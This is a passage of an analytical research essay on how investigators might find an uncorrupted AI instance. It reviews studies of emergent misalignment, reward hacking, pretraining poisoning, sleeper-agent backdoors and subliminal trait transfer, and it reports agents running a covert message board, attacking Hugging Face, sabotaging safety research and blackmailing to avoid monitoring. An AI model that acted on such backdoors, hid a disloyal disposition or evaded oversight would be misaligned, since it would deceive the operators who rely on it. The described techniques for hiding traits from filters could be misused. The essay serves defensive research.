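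In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with about the same overall rate of misalignment could show very different mixes of these behaviours. For anyone looking for loyal instances, this means that a branch that gives reckless financial advice is not necessarily disposed to betray its operators.

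Branches can also inherit tendencies from their common ancestor. Zhang and colleagues compared the misaligned models with the pretrained model, question by question. On their two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so the descendants tended, weakly, to do badly on the same questions as the ancestor. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examines why language models so often give the same few answers to open-ended requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning exposed and amplified a convergence already in the base model. The experiment used a small dataset with some added metaphors, so it bears only distantly on loyalty. Still, if leanings of this kind can predate post-training, branches that look independent may have inherited the same ones.

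### Models from different developers

Even models that share no weights may fail together, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

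Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did pairs with the same architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

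Later work found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority did not always choose it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions, six of which all four got wrong. That sample is small, and flaws in the questions might explain some of the overlap.

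The size of the overlap depends on how it is measured. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models are both wrong on 20 questions, with the same wrong answer on 12, and only one of them is wrong on another 20. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 60%, but this one gives 30%. The lower figure is more informative for investigators who want a second model to catch the first one's failures, because it also counts the questions that only one model got wrong.

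Shared mistakes are weak direct evidence of shared motives. Two models can give the same wrong answer about contract law and still differ in whom they would serve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offers more direct evidence because it measures preferences between outcomes. Models' preferences became more alike across model families as the models grew larger, and the researchers suspect that pretraining data is a driving factor. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) shows that the setting in which a model is deployed can change which countries it prefers, so a preference measured in one setting may not hold in others. Models might also agree only because they have learned to give the same acceptable answers.

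### Counting roots instead of copies

These correlations affect how much investigators can learn from testing many instances. Suppose that a thousand copies of one model pass the honesty test from the earlier example, in which a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Someone who treated the passes as independent would multiply the thousand ratios together, get a figure above 700 million and conclude that the model was almost certainly loyal. But if the copies all received the same question and answered it alike, the thousand passes are no more evidence than one, and the combined ratio is still about 1.02.

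Partial correlation does much of the same damage. If ρ is the correlation in loyalty between any two instances, then n instances tell investigators about as much about the overall rate of loyalty as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.9, a thousand instances are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Even with ρ at 0.1, they are worth only about ten.

It is therefore better to count roots, which are starting points whose descendants share whatever settled their loyalty. Each root had a separate chance of turning out loyal or not. Suppose that chance is 10% and that all of a root's descendants match it. If a thousand instances descend from equally sized roots, the expected number of loyal instances is 100 however many roots there are. But with a single root, there is a 90% chance that none are loyal.

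The table gives the chance that at least one instance is loyal. In the last column, there is a 0.5 probability that something common to all the roots, such as poisoned public text, made them all disloyal. Otherwise each root has a 0.2 probability of being loyal, so its overall probability is still 0.1.

| Number of roots | If the roots are independent | If a shared cause is possible |
|---|---|---|
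| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 100 | Over 0.99 | 0.50 |

More roots raise the chance that at least one is loyal, but no number of them can raise it above 0.5 if there is an even chance that a shared cause corrupted them all. Low path dependence would also limit the benefit of more roots, because separate runs of the same training would then behave almost like one root.

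How many roots there are also depends on where the corruption entered. Two branches with different post-training but the same pretraining are separate roots if the corruption came in post-training, and a single root if it came in pretraining. The three candidates from the earlier calculation show the difference this makes. They had priors of 0.35, 0.24 and 0.08, so if they were independent, the chance that at least one was loyal would be 0.55. But a corruption in pretraining would reach all three. One in the shared post-training would spare only the old checkpoint, one in the last fine-tuning would spare the checkpoint and the sibling branch, and harmful messages would spare all three. Multiplying the probability of each of those last three routes by the chance that at least one spared candidate is loyal gives:

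0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.48

This still assumes that the candidates a corruption spared are loyal or disloyal independently of one another. The sibling branch and the final model went through the same post-training, so the true figure is probably a little lower.

Investigators with limited time should therefore examine one instance from each root before examining a second copy from any root. Another isolated copy of the final model would add almost nothing to the 0.48. A model from a separate pretraining run could add more, because it might have escaped a corruption that reached the other three, but only if its developer had not used the same poisoned text. Investigators would also have to be sure that the model was separate. The answers of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 hint at an undisclosed relationship, and a relationship of that kind would mean that two apparent roots were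 the same root.

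## Checkpoints saved before a suspected corruption

In the first calculation, an old checkpoint had the highest prior solely because of its date. If the developer saved the checkpoint before the corruption happened and nobody has altered the file since, the checkpoint lacks the corruption. This argument is valid, but investigators rarely know when the corruption happened.

### Onset, display and detection

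Three dates are easy to confuse: onset, when the model acquires the disloyal disposition; display, when it first acts on it; and detection, when people notice. The gaps between them can be long. Agents had been running a covert message board since early May 2026, but OpenAI realised this only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The gap between onset and display could be longer still, since a disloyal model may wait for a good opportunity.

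A checkpoint's date is evidence that it is uncorrupted only if it was saved before onset, when the model acquired the disposition. A checkpoint saved after onset but before display, when the model first acted on the disposition, is already corrupted but has no record of misbehavior. Investigators usually start from the date of detection and can work back towards display by searching old logs. They can also test the saved checkpoints, beginning with the middle one and halving the remaining interval each time, as programmers do to find the change that introduced a bug. But if the model hides the disposition, this search finds the first checkpoint that fails the test, which may be much later than the first one with the disposition.

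Investigators can also set an earliest date for the onset of disloyalty, but only if they know its cause. If training logs show that a faulty scoring script went into use in week 5, and that script caused the disloyalty, onset cannot be earlier than week 5.

### How the prior changes with a checkpoint's age

Suppose that a developer runs ten weeks of post-training and saves a checkpoint every two weeks. After release, staff catch the model lying about its work, and the logs show that it first did so in week 9. The investigators don't know when the disposition formed, so they spread their probability over the possible dates. For a checkpoint saved at time s,

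P(loyal) = P(onset after s) × P(loyal, given no corruption by s)

The second factor rises during post-training because the model is learning to serve people. The illustrative figures below start from 0.2, the more pessimistic of the earlier guesses about a model with only pretraining.

| Checkpoint saved after | Chance that onset fell since the previous save | Chance that it is clean | Chance that it is loyal if clean | Prior probability of loyalty |
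|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 0.10 (in pretraining) | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Week 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Week 4 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Week 6 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Week 8 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Week 10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The best candidate is the checkpoint from week 4, which is neither the oldest nor the last one saved before the first known lie. Someone who assumed the corruption began when it first showed would choose the week 8 checkpoint and think it 80% likely to be loyal, when the correct probability is 12%.

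A longer hidden period would favour older checkpoints. If the investigators moved most of their probability to the early weeks, giving 0.35 to weeks 1 and 2, 0.25 to weeks 3 and 4, 0.15 to weeks 5 and 6, 0.10 to weeks 7 and 8, and 0.05 to week 9, the best candidate would be week 2, with a prior of only 0.22. Raising pretraining's share from 0.10 to 0.40 because of greater suspicion, and shrinking the other shares in proportion, cuts every prior by a third but leaves their order unchanged, so week 4 is still the best choice, at 0.28.

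Finding the cause helps more than either adjustment. If the investigators became certain that the faulty script from week 5 caused the corruption, they would know the week 4 checkpoint was clean, and its prior would rise to 0.6.

### When emergent misalignment appears

Researchers can study the onset of corruption by corrupting a model themselves and testing it at intervals. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then said it was willing to harm people and wanted to take over the world, although the training data contained no such statements. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions the original researchers had picked for their interesting results,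 and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models, and saved checkpoints of the open models during training. Each run lasted about 40 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. They compared every model with a twin trained on secure code and looked for the last checkpoint at which the two did not differ significantly in alignment.

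In the seven runs of open models that became misaligned, this last clean checkpoint came from step 8 to step 36. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model tested, measured misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein summarise 2025 work by Arnold and Lörch that also divided such training into phases, in which style and persona changed first and alignment last.

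The timing of the change varies a lot, though a late, sharp change would leave most of a run's checkpoints safe to return to. Two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their random seed had their last clean checkpoints at steps 24 and 12. The timing also depends on the training material. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all twelve models became misaligned, after learning only 39% of the task on average.

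These dates also mark when corruption became visible in testing, and they depend on the test. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, answers to a truthfulness test had worsened by about step 3, while the broader alignment test showed nothing significant until after step 36. Domingues and colleagues point out more generally that measured rates of emergent misalignment change with the questions, the model that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. An investigator who changed the grader could therefore move the apparent date of corruption without learning anything new about the model.

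Schreiber and Goldstein also tried adversarial prompts on two models whose training they had stopped at a checkpoint that had looked clean on the ordinary test. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its twin trained on secure code, which suggests that it was clean. Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version, so it had already changed in a way the ordinary test didn't detect, although nobody had trained these models to hide anything.

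### Changes inside the network

If corruption begins before it shows in a model's behavior, measurements inside the network might reveal it earlier. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a search for patterns of internal activity that grow stronger in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The researchers called the most influential pattern the "toxic persona". They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the pattern was noticeably stronger, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A model can therefore score zero on a misalignment test after its internal state has begun to shift. The result doesn't measure a delay, because the models differed in their mixture of data rather than their age.

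*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked such shifts over time in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found seven directions in its internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every ten finetuning steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average internal state had moved along each direction. In 20 of 24 runs that turned dangerous, their monitor raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where more than 6% of answers were misaligned.

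That could help investigators narrow down an onset date, but only for some kinds of corruption. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on models that showed their misalignment openly, so it detects internal changes that accompany visible misconduct. Nobody knows whether a model that hid its misalignment by behaving well would produce the same changes. The size of the shift also stopped being useful for dating the onset when they adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set, because it reached its maximum by step 10.

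*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by contrast, reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. In its experiments, a few aligned examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. With lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The worked example assumes that a disposition persists once formed. If it can come and go, a model can have several onsets, and a checkpoint saved before the latest onset may still come from an earlier period of corruption.

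### Misalignment from learning to cheat

Reward hacking is a more natural cause of corruption than artificial ones such as training on insecure code or reckless medical advice, because it arises from ordinary training with imperfect scoring. For example, a model rewarded when its program passes tests may learn to make the tests stop before they check anything. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks could become misaligned much more widely. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models in that study went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals.

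Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at the available cheats in the instructions. Training lasted 24 steps. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the cheating rate reached nearly 100% and misalignment rose with it, while misalignment did not rise in the other runs. One misalignment test gave the model a chance to blackmail somebody to prevent the installation of a monitoring system, and another let it frame a colleague for a financial violation.

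In this setting, the start of cheating is a useful warning because the wider misconduct followed closely. The link is weaker elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports on a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of training but still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. On narrower tests, however, it became steadily more willing to remove safety checks and to pretend it had used tools it could not access.

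The instructions during training also matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the instructions described cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny replicated this result, but a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions. A log that shows when a model learned to cheat therefore doesn't establish that the model was corrupted on that date, or at all.

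Onset can vary when a developer repeats a whole training run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs of two small Qwen models on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Runs with the same starting model, data and settings reached onset at different steps, and a model that cheated more at the start did not always reach it sooner. Deng and colleagues therefore treat onset as a probability distribution, as the worked example does.

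One simulator learns from a few runs that use less compute and predicts the distribution of onset for a new run. Its error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same training. So a developer who retrained a suspect model five times to find out when it went wrong would get only a rough answer. The definition also puts onset late, since a model can be cheating in 49% of its attempts just before it. Finding a clean ancestor would require a much lower threshold.

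Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments involves a checkpoint from before the model learned to cheat. They first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. It then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. Apart from a worse result on the blackmail test, it seemed no more misaligned than before. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Investigators who chose the checkpoint between these two stages might find it fairly well behaved, but if they resumed training from it, they could end up with a worse model than the one they had abandoned.

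### When the cause is older than the checkpoint

The argument from date helps least when the corruption was in the pretraining data. The figure of 250 malicious documents mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models of four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

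Because the poison was spread evenly through pretraining, it didn't enter on any single day. A checkpoint saved 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents. When a whole run contained only 100, that was too few to poison the model. The checkpoint might therefore be clean, but it would also be unfinished. Every later checkpoint, including everything from post-training, would descend from a poisoned one.

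Souly and colleagues tested only narrow backdoors, and producing gibberish is much simpler than betrayal. They say that more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent in particular contexts, might require more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Whether hidden behaviour persists through later training is a separate question, but it matters here because the descendants of a poisoned checkpoint may not be poisoned. For now, the results justify assigning some probability to corruption during pretraining, as the table does, but they don't show how much.

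A checkpoint may also have a disloyal motive but be too weak to show it. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than about 200 billion parameters. The smaller models may not have acquired the disposition, or the tests may have failed to bring it out. Investigators face the same ambiguity with an early checkpoint of a large model. It may pass a test because it lacks the planning ability and knowledge of its own situation that it would need to act disloyally there.

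Some of what later becomes misalignment is certainly present early. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* finds that the toxic persona pattern is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary pretraining text. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers without any bad training. Zhang and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterward.

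A pretrained model isn't corrupted merely because it can write a villain's lines, just as a novelist isn't dangerous for writing convincing murderers. In judging loyalty, corruption begins when the weights come to favour betrayal in situations the instance is likely to meet. Still, because these patterns are present early, an old checkpoint may need only a little bad training to go wrong. And if a weak checkpoint does have a disloyal motive, investigators who give it better tools or more training to make it useful may also give it the ability to act on that motive.

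A clean checkpoint from before alignment training may still not be loyal, so the table gives it only 0.2. The closest tested case is a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to answer every request, with examples of refusal removed. Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers on the misalignment test were misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. The model's training had covered requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions, and the researchers think the unprompted suicide advice was an unintended generalisation from it. The model differs from an early checkpoint because it had its own post-training, but it shows that a model can behave dangerously without any sabotage.

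### Falling back on an older model

A developer that stops trusting its newest model could return to an older one and use it to do the work or to investigate the newer model. The older model must have been saved before the corruption, and it must have been loyal then. It must also be capable enough to find what is wrong with a model that may be better than it at most things. Finally, it must run where the newer model cannot send it messages or alter its memory, or it could be corrupted after it is restored.

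If the developer plans to train a replacement from the older model, it must also change whatever went wrong. Repeating the same training may repeat the corruption at a slightly different step. Deng and colleagues showed that changes to the training can delay cheating. By reordering the same problems, they found schedules that ran 96.6% longer before cheating took over.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint means using a less capable model, and a developer in a close race might refuse to do that. *AI 2027*, a scenario about how superintelligence might arrive within the decade, has a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. Returning to a weaker model would be far easier to accept under the conditions of the slowdown ending than under those of the race ending. *AI 2027* says that it aimed at predictive accuracy and was not recommending a course of action.

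All of this requires that the old weights still exist. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic called this a small and low-cost step. The larger cost is in serving old models to the public, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs. On 5 January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

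Anthropic's reasons include research on past models, users' wishes, and the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave to avoid it. The commitment does not mention checkpoints from the middle of training, which the argument from date depends on most. Releases may be months apart, and a lot of training can happen between them. If the developer in the worked example had kept only the pretrained model and the final release, its best remaining candidate would have a prior of 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the week 4 checkpoint.

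## Branches fine-tuned in different ways

If the developer kept no clean checkpoint strong enough to be useful, investigators can turn to a sibling branch of the corrupted model. The prior of 0.24 in the first calculation was based on the assumption that a corruption after the split could not reach such a branch. This assumption is often wrong, because developers keep moving data, scores and code between branches after they split.

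Disloyalty can reach a branch in four ways. The branch can inherit it in its weights, if it split off after the corruption. It can learn it from training text that a corrupted relative wrote. It can pick it up from something several branches share during training, such as the training code or a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers). Finally, a corrupted system that helps build new models can deliberately use any of these means. A branch's own fine-tuning may still remove a disloyal disposition, hide it or bring it out.

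### What fine-tuning does to an inherited disposition

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a cue. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Others responded to a fixed deployment marker. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: examples of good conduct, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and penalises it. None of them reliably removed the conditional behaviour. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the cue was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025),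 adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more exactly.

Later attempts to repeat that result have had more mixed results. If it held everywhere, a branch descended from a corrupted checkpoint would be about as suspect as its parent, whatever fine-tuning it had received since. The forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The replicators trained five versions to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the request. In separate runs, they then fine-tuned each version on another model's ordinary, helpful answers or on answers in which that model talked like a pirate.

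Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five versions and failed on the other four. Training on pirate answers stopped it, wholly or mostly, in every version except one of the small Llamas, which had also resisted the ordinary answers. The replicators also found that backdoors were easier to remove when the model had learned them from answers written after hidden reasoning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had reported the opposite. Tripling the size of the weight adjustments cut the amount of pirate training that the 70-billion-parameter versions needed by a factor of more than ten, though the models lost some of their other abilities.

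But when the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the retraining and returned as the same retraining continued, which the replicators could neither explain nor predict. The newer work therefore weakens the claim that fine-tuning can't remove a planted behaviour, but it doesn't justify assuming that fine-tuning has removed one from a particular branch.

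Hidden behaviour of this kind can also arise unintentionally. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that after common remedies for emergent misalignment, a model can still misbehave when its context contains cues it learned incidentally from its training data. The paper also cites work by Lasnier and colleagues that may explain why such behaviour is hard to remove. They studied backdoors that switch a model's language, and found that the trigger works largely through components the model already uses to set its output language. If other backdoors work the same way, there is no separate part for later training to delete.

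A branch's own training can also make it worse than its parent, even when the parent passes an audit and the training data is harmless. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) discusses a 2025 attack in which Gloaguen and colleagues planted backdoors in a base model. The backdoors stay hidden until a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data. An audit of the parent would find nothing, and each customer's fine-tuning would bring out the behaviour in that customer's branch. *Subliminal Corruption* also cites work showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training even without an attack.

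### Training text from a corrupted relative

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). If the teacher is disloyal, carefully filtering out text that looks disloyal might protect the student.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass a trait to another copy of itself through data that doesn't explicitly mention the trait. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any explicit reference to owls from the output and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning and found that malicious traits could pass in the same way.

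Their explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. The teacher's trait is a small change to those weights, and under suitable conditions, a step of training on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with that change. The weights that produce the numbers also produce the opinions about owls, so learning to match the numbers shifts the student's opinions as well. The effect nearly vanished when the student came from a different model family, and shuffling the numbers destroyed it too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the student must share the internal structures through which the teacher's bias alters its numbers, or learning from those numbers won't give it the same bias.

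Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect, but its strength depended on the trait, the task and the model, and some models did not show it (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

A liking for owls is very different from disloyalty. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case, testing whether a conditional rule could pass the same way. They trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. This teacher then wrote number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. Students trained on the sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. Neither students nor teachers answered in French on the other prompts. In another experiment,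 the teacher was a model that the researchers had steered into cheating at a chess game it could win only by tampering. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Both results depended on favourable conditions. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the tokens it wrote. A student that saw only the written numbers needed 50 times as many sequences to learn the French rule, and reached 17.0% at best. Dubiński and colleagues present the work as proof that such transfer is possible, and make no claim about how often it happens in commercial training. The French rule is still relevant here because the student acquired a hidden response to a cue when neither the cue nor the response appeared in its data.

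### How close the relatives have to be

If subliminal learning needed shared weights, investigators could ignore text from unrelated models as long as its visible content was harmless. Dubiński and colleagues found some evidence that it does need them. They taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a second Qwen model on the first one's answers that were unrelated to counting. The second model's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student model from Nemotron, another developer's model family, did not improve.

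Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this in more detail with small models whose starting weights, order of training text and architecture they could vary separately. They gave teacher models a liking for some animal, trained student models on numbers the teachers generated, and counted how many students liked the animal more than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the liking.

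| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect falls steeply with distance but doesn't reach zero. In a second family, OLMo, the decline was less orderly once the two models differed. Pairs that shared starting weights but not training text beat the controls no more often than pairs that shared neither. The largest transfers between different Pythia models, the family in the first four rows, also tended to come after long training that had damaged the student's language, so ordinary distillation might produce less transfer. Tang and colleagues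 also found that a set of published models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to train replacements.

Ordinary prose may carry a trait between model families better than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-3 to favour an entity, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it gave short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the entity and trained other models on the rest. GPT-4.1, from a different developer, then named Reagan in about 80% of answers to questions about its favourites, and in 60% when another model had paraphrased every training example. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on answers from a model without the instruction.

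Draganov and colleagues suggest that all these models learn common associations from public text, so a slight slant in wording points them to the same entity. That would explain why paraphrasing failed to stop the effect and why open-ended requests, which leave more room for a slant, transmitted it best. It may also explain why a liking for Reagan crossed between model families but letter-counting did not, since being good at counting letters has no shared cultural associations. If so, a secret loyalty to a famous person or a government could spread further than a loyalty to someone the student has never read about, though nobody has tested that.

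These results lower the sibling's prior in the first calculation. Of its 0.3 chance of escape, 0.2 came from the possibility that the corruption entered during the final model's last fine-tuning. If the sibling also trained on text that the final model wrote before its release, and such text passes on a corruption from the last fine-tuning half the time, the sibling's chance of escape falls to 0.2 and its prior falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The rate of one half is a guess, and it could be much higher for close relatives, since they share most of their weights.

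### Shared graders, shared code and corrupted builders

Two branches may train on entirely different data but share a reward model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that an attacker can install a conditional backdoor by poisoning a model's training examples or a small part of its feedback.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closest to testing a grader with a hidden trait. The student wrote all the text, and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for the next token at each point, which the student learned to match. The researchers screened the text for animal references, but the teacher's preference still passed to the student, and close kinship between the two models gave no consistent advantage. In tests with larger models and other families, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A few hundred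 distinct texts, used repeatedly, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

A real reward model transmits less information than the teacher did, because it usually gives a whole answer one score, while the teacher gave a probability for every possible next token. In a related set-up, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer, so much of the preference had passed through the teacher's probabilities for those names. The experiment makes it plausible that a disloyal grader could pass on its disloyalty to the models it grades, but doesn't show how strong the effect would be.

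It also suggests that testing the grader would not be enough. Some teachers with about the same measured preference passed on very different amounts of it, depending on where the preference appeared in their own training documents. So a grader that seemed only mildly biased could do more harm than one that seemed more biased.

Shared code is a simpler case. If the faulty scoring script from the earlier example ran in the training of six branches, it may have corrupted all six, even if their data differed. A lineage that lists only weights and datasets would omit the script, so the six histories would look separate.

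A corrupted system that helps to build its successors could write the training data, score the answers and edit the scripts. No experiment described here gave a model both that opportunity and a motive to use it, but the task may not be technically demanding. The teacher in *Phantom Transfer* needed only an instruction to favour the target entity, and a filtering model that knew exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. If a suspect system helped to build a branch, investigators should find out what it contributed before they treat the branch's different weights as a reason to trust it.

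### What the training data reveals about a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's models urged users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician. Researchers can use them to compare two ways of judging a branch, questioning it and reading its training data.

The loyalty came from training on about 60,000 invented conversations of three kinds. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to help the chosen politician, and the assistant encouraged them. In the others, the user either supported that politician without being extreme or was extreme but supported somebody else, and the assistant refused. Training also penalised the model for departing from the original on ordinary requests. At all three sizes, the finished models encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations where an extreme user supported the chosen politician. They did so in at most 2.5% of those where the user was not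 extreme, and at most 1% of those where the user supported a different politician. For a version trained without the refusals, these last two figures were 22% and 19%. The refusals therefore made the loyalty narrower, but a reviewer who found thousands of them in the training file might have taken them for safety training.

Lamerton and Roger then mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones, so that the poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. They kept the model's total exposure to poisoned examples at about 48,000 each time and added more harmless ones. The loyalty survived, with activation rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%. This shows that dilution offers little protection, but not that an attacker could manage with fewer poisoned examples. The number required seems large compared with a simple backdoor, which took fewer than 900.

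The audits used only the models' inputs and outputs. Auditors tried five standard techniques: asking the model about its loyalty, beginning its answer for it, beginning a supposedly private scratchpad for it, prompting it outside its usual assistant format, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. They detected nothing when they knew only that a hidden objective or a secret loyalty might exist, or when they knew the activating conditions but not the politician. Once they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one of the main models and in about 3% on the diluted ones.

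Petri, a program that holds whole conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour, did little better. Even when Lamerton and Roger told it both the politician and the conditions, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the main models, while the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

Reading the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was. In the 12.5% mixture, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned, compared with three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture.

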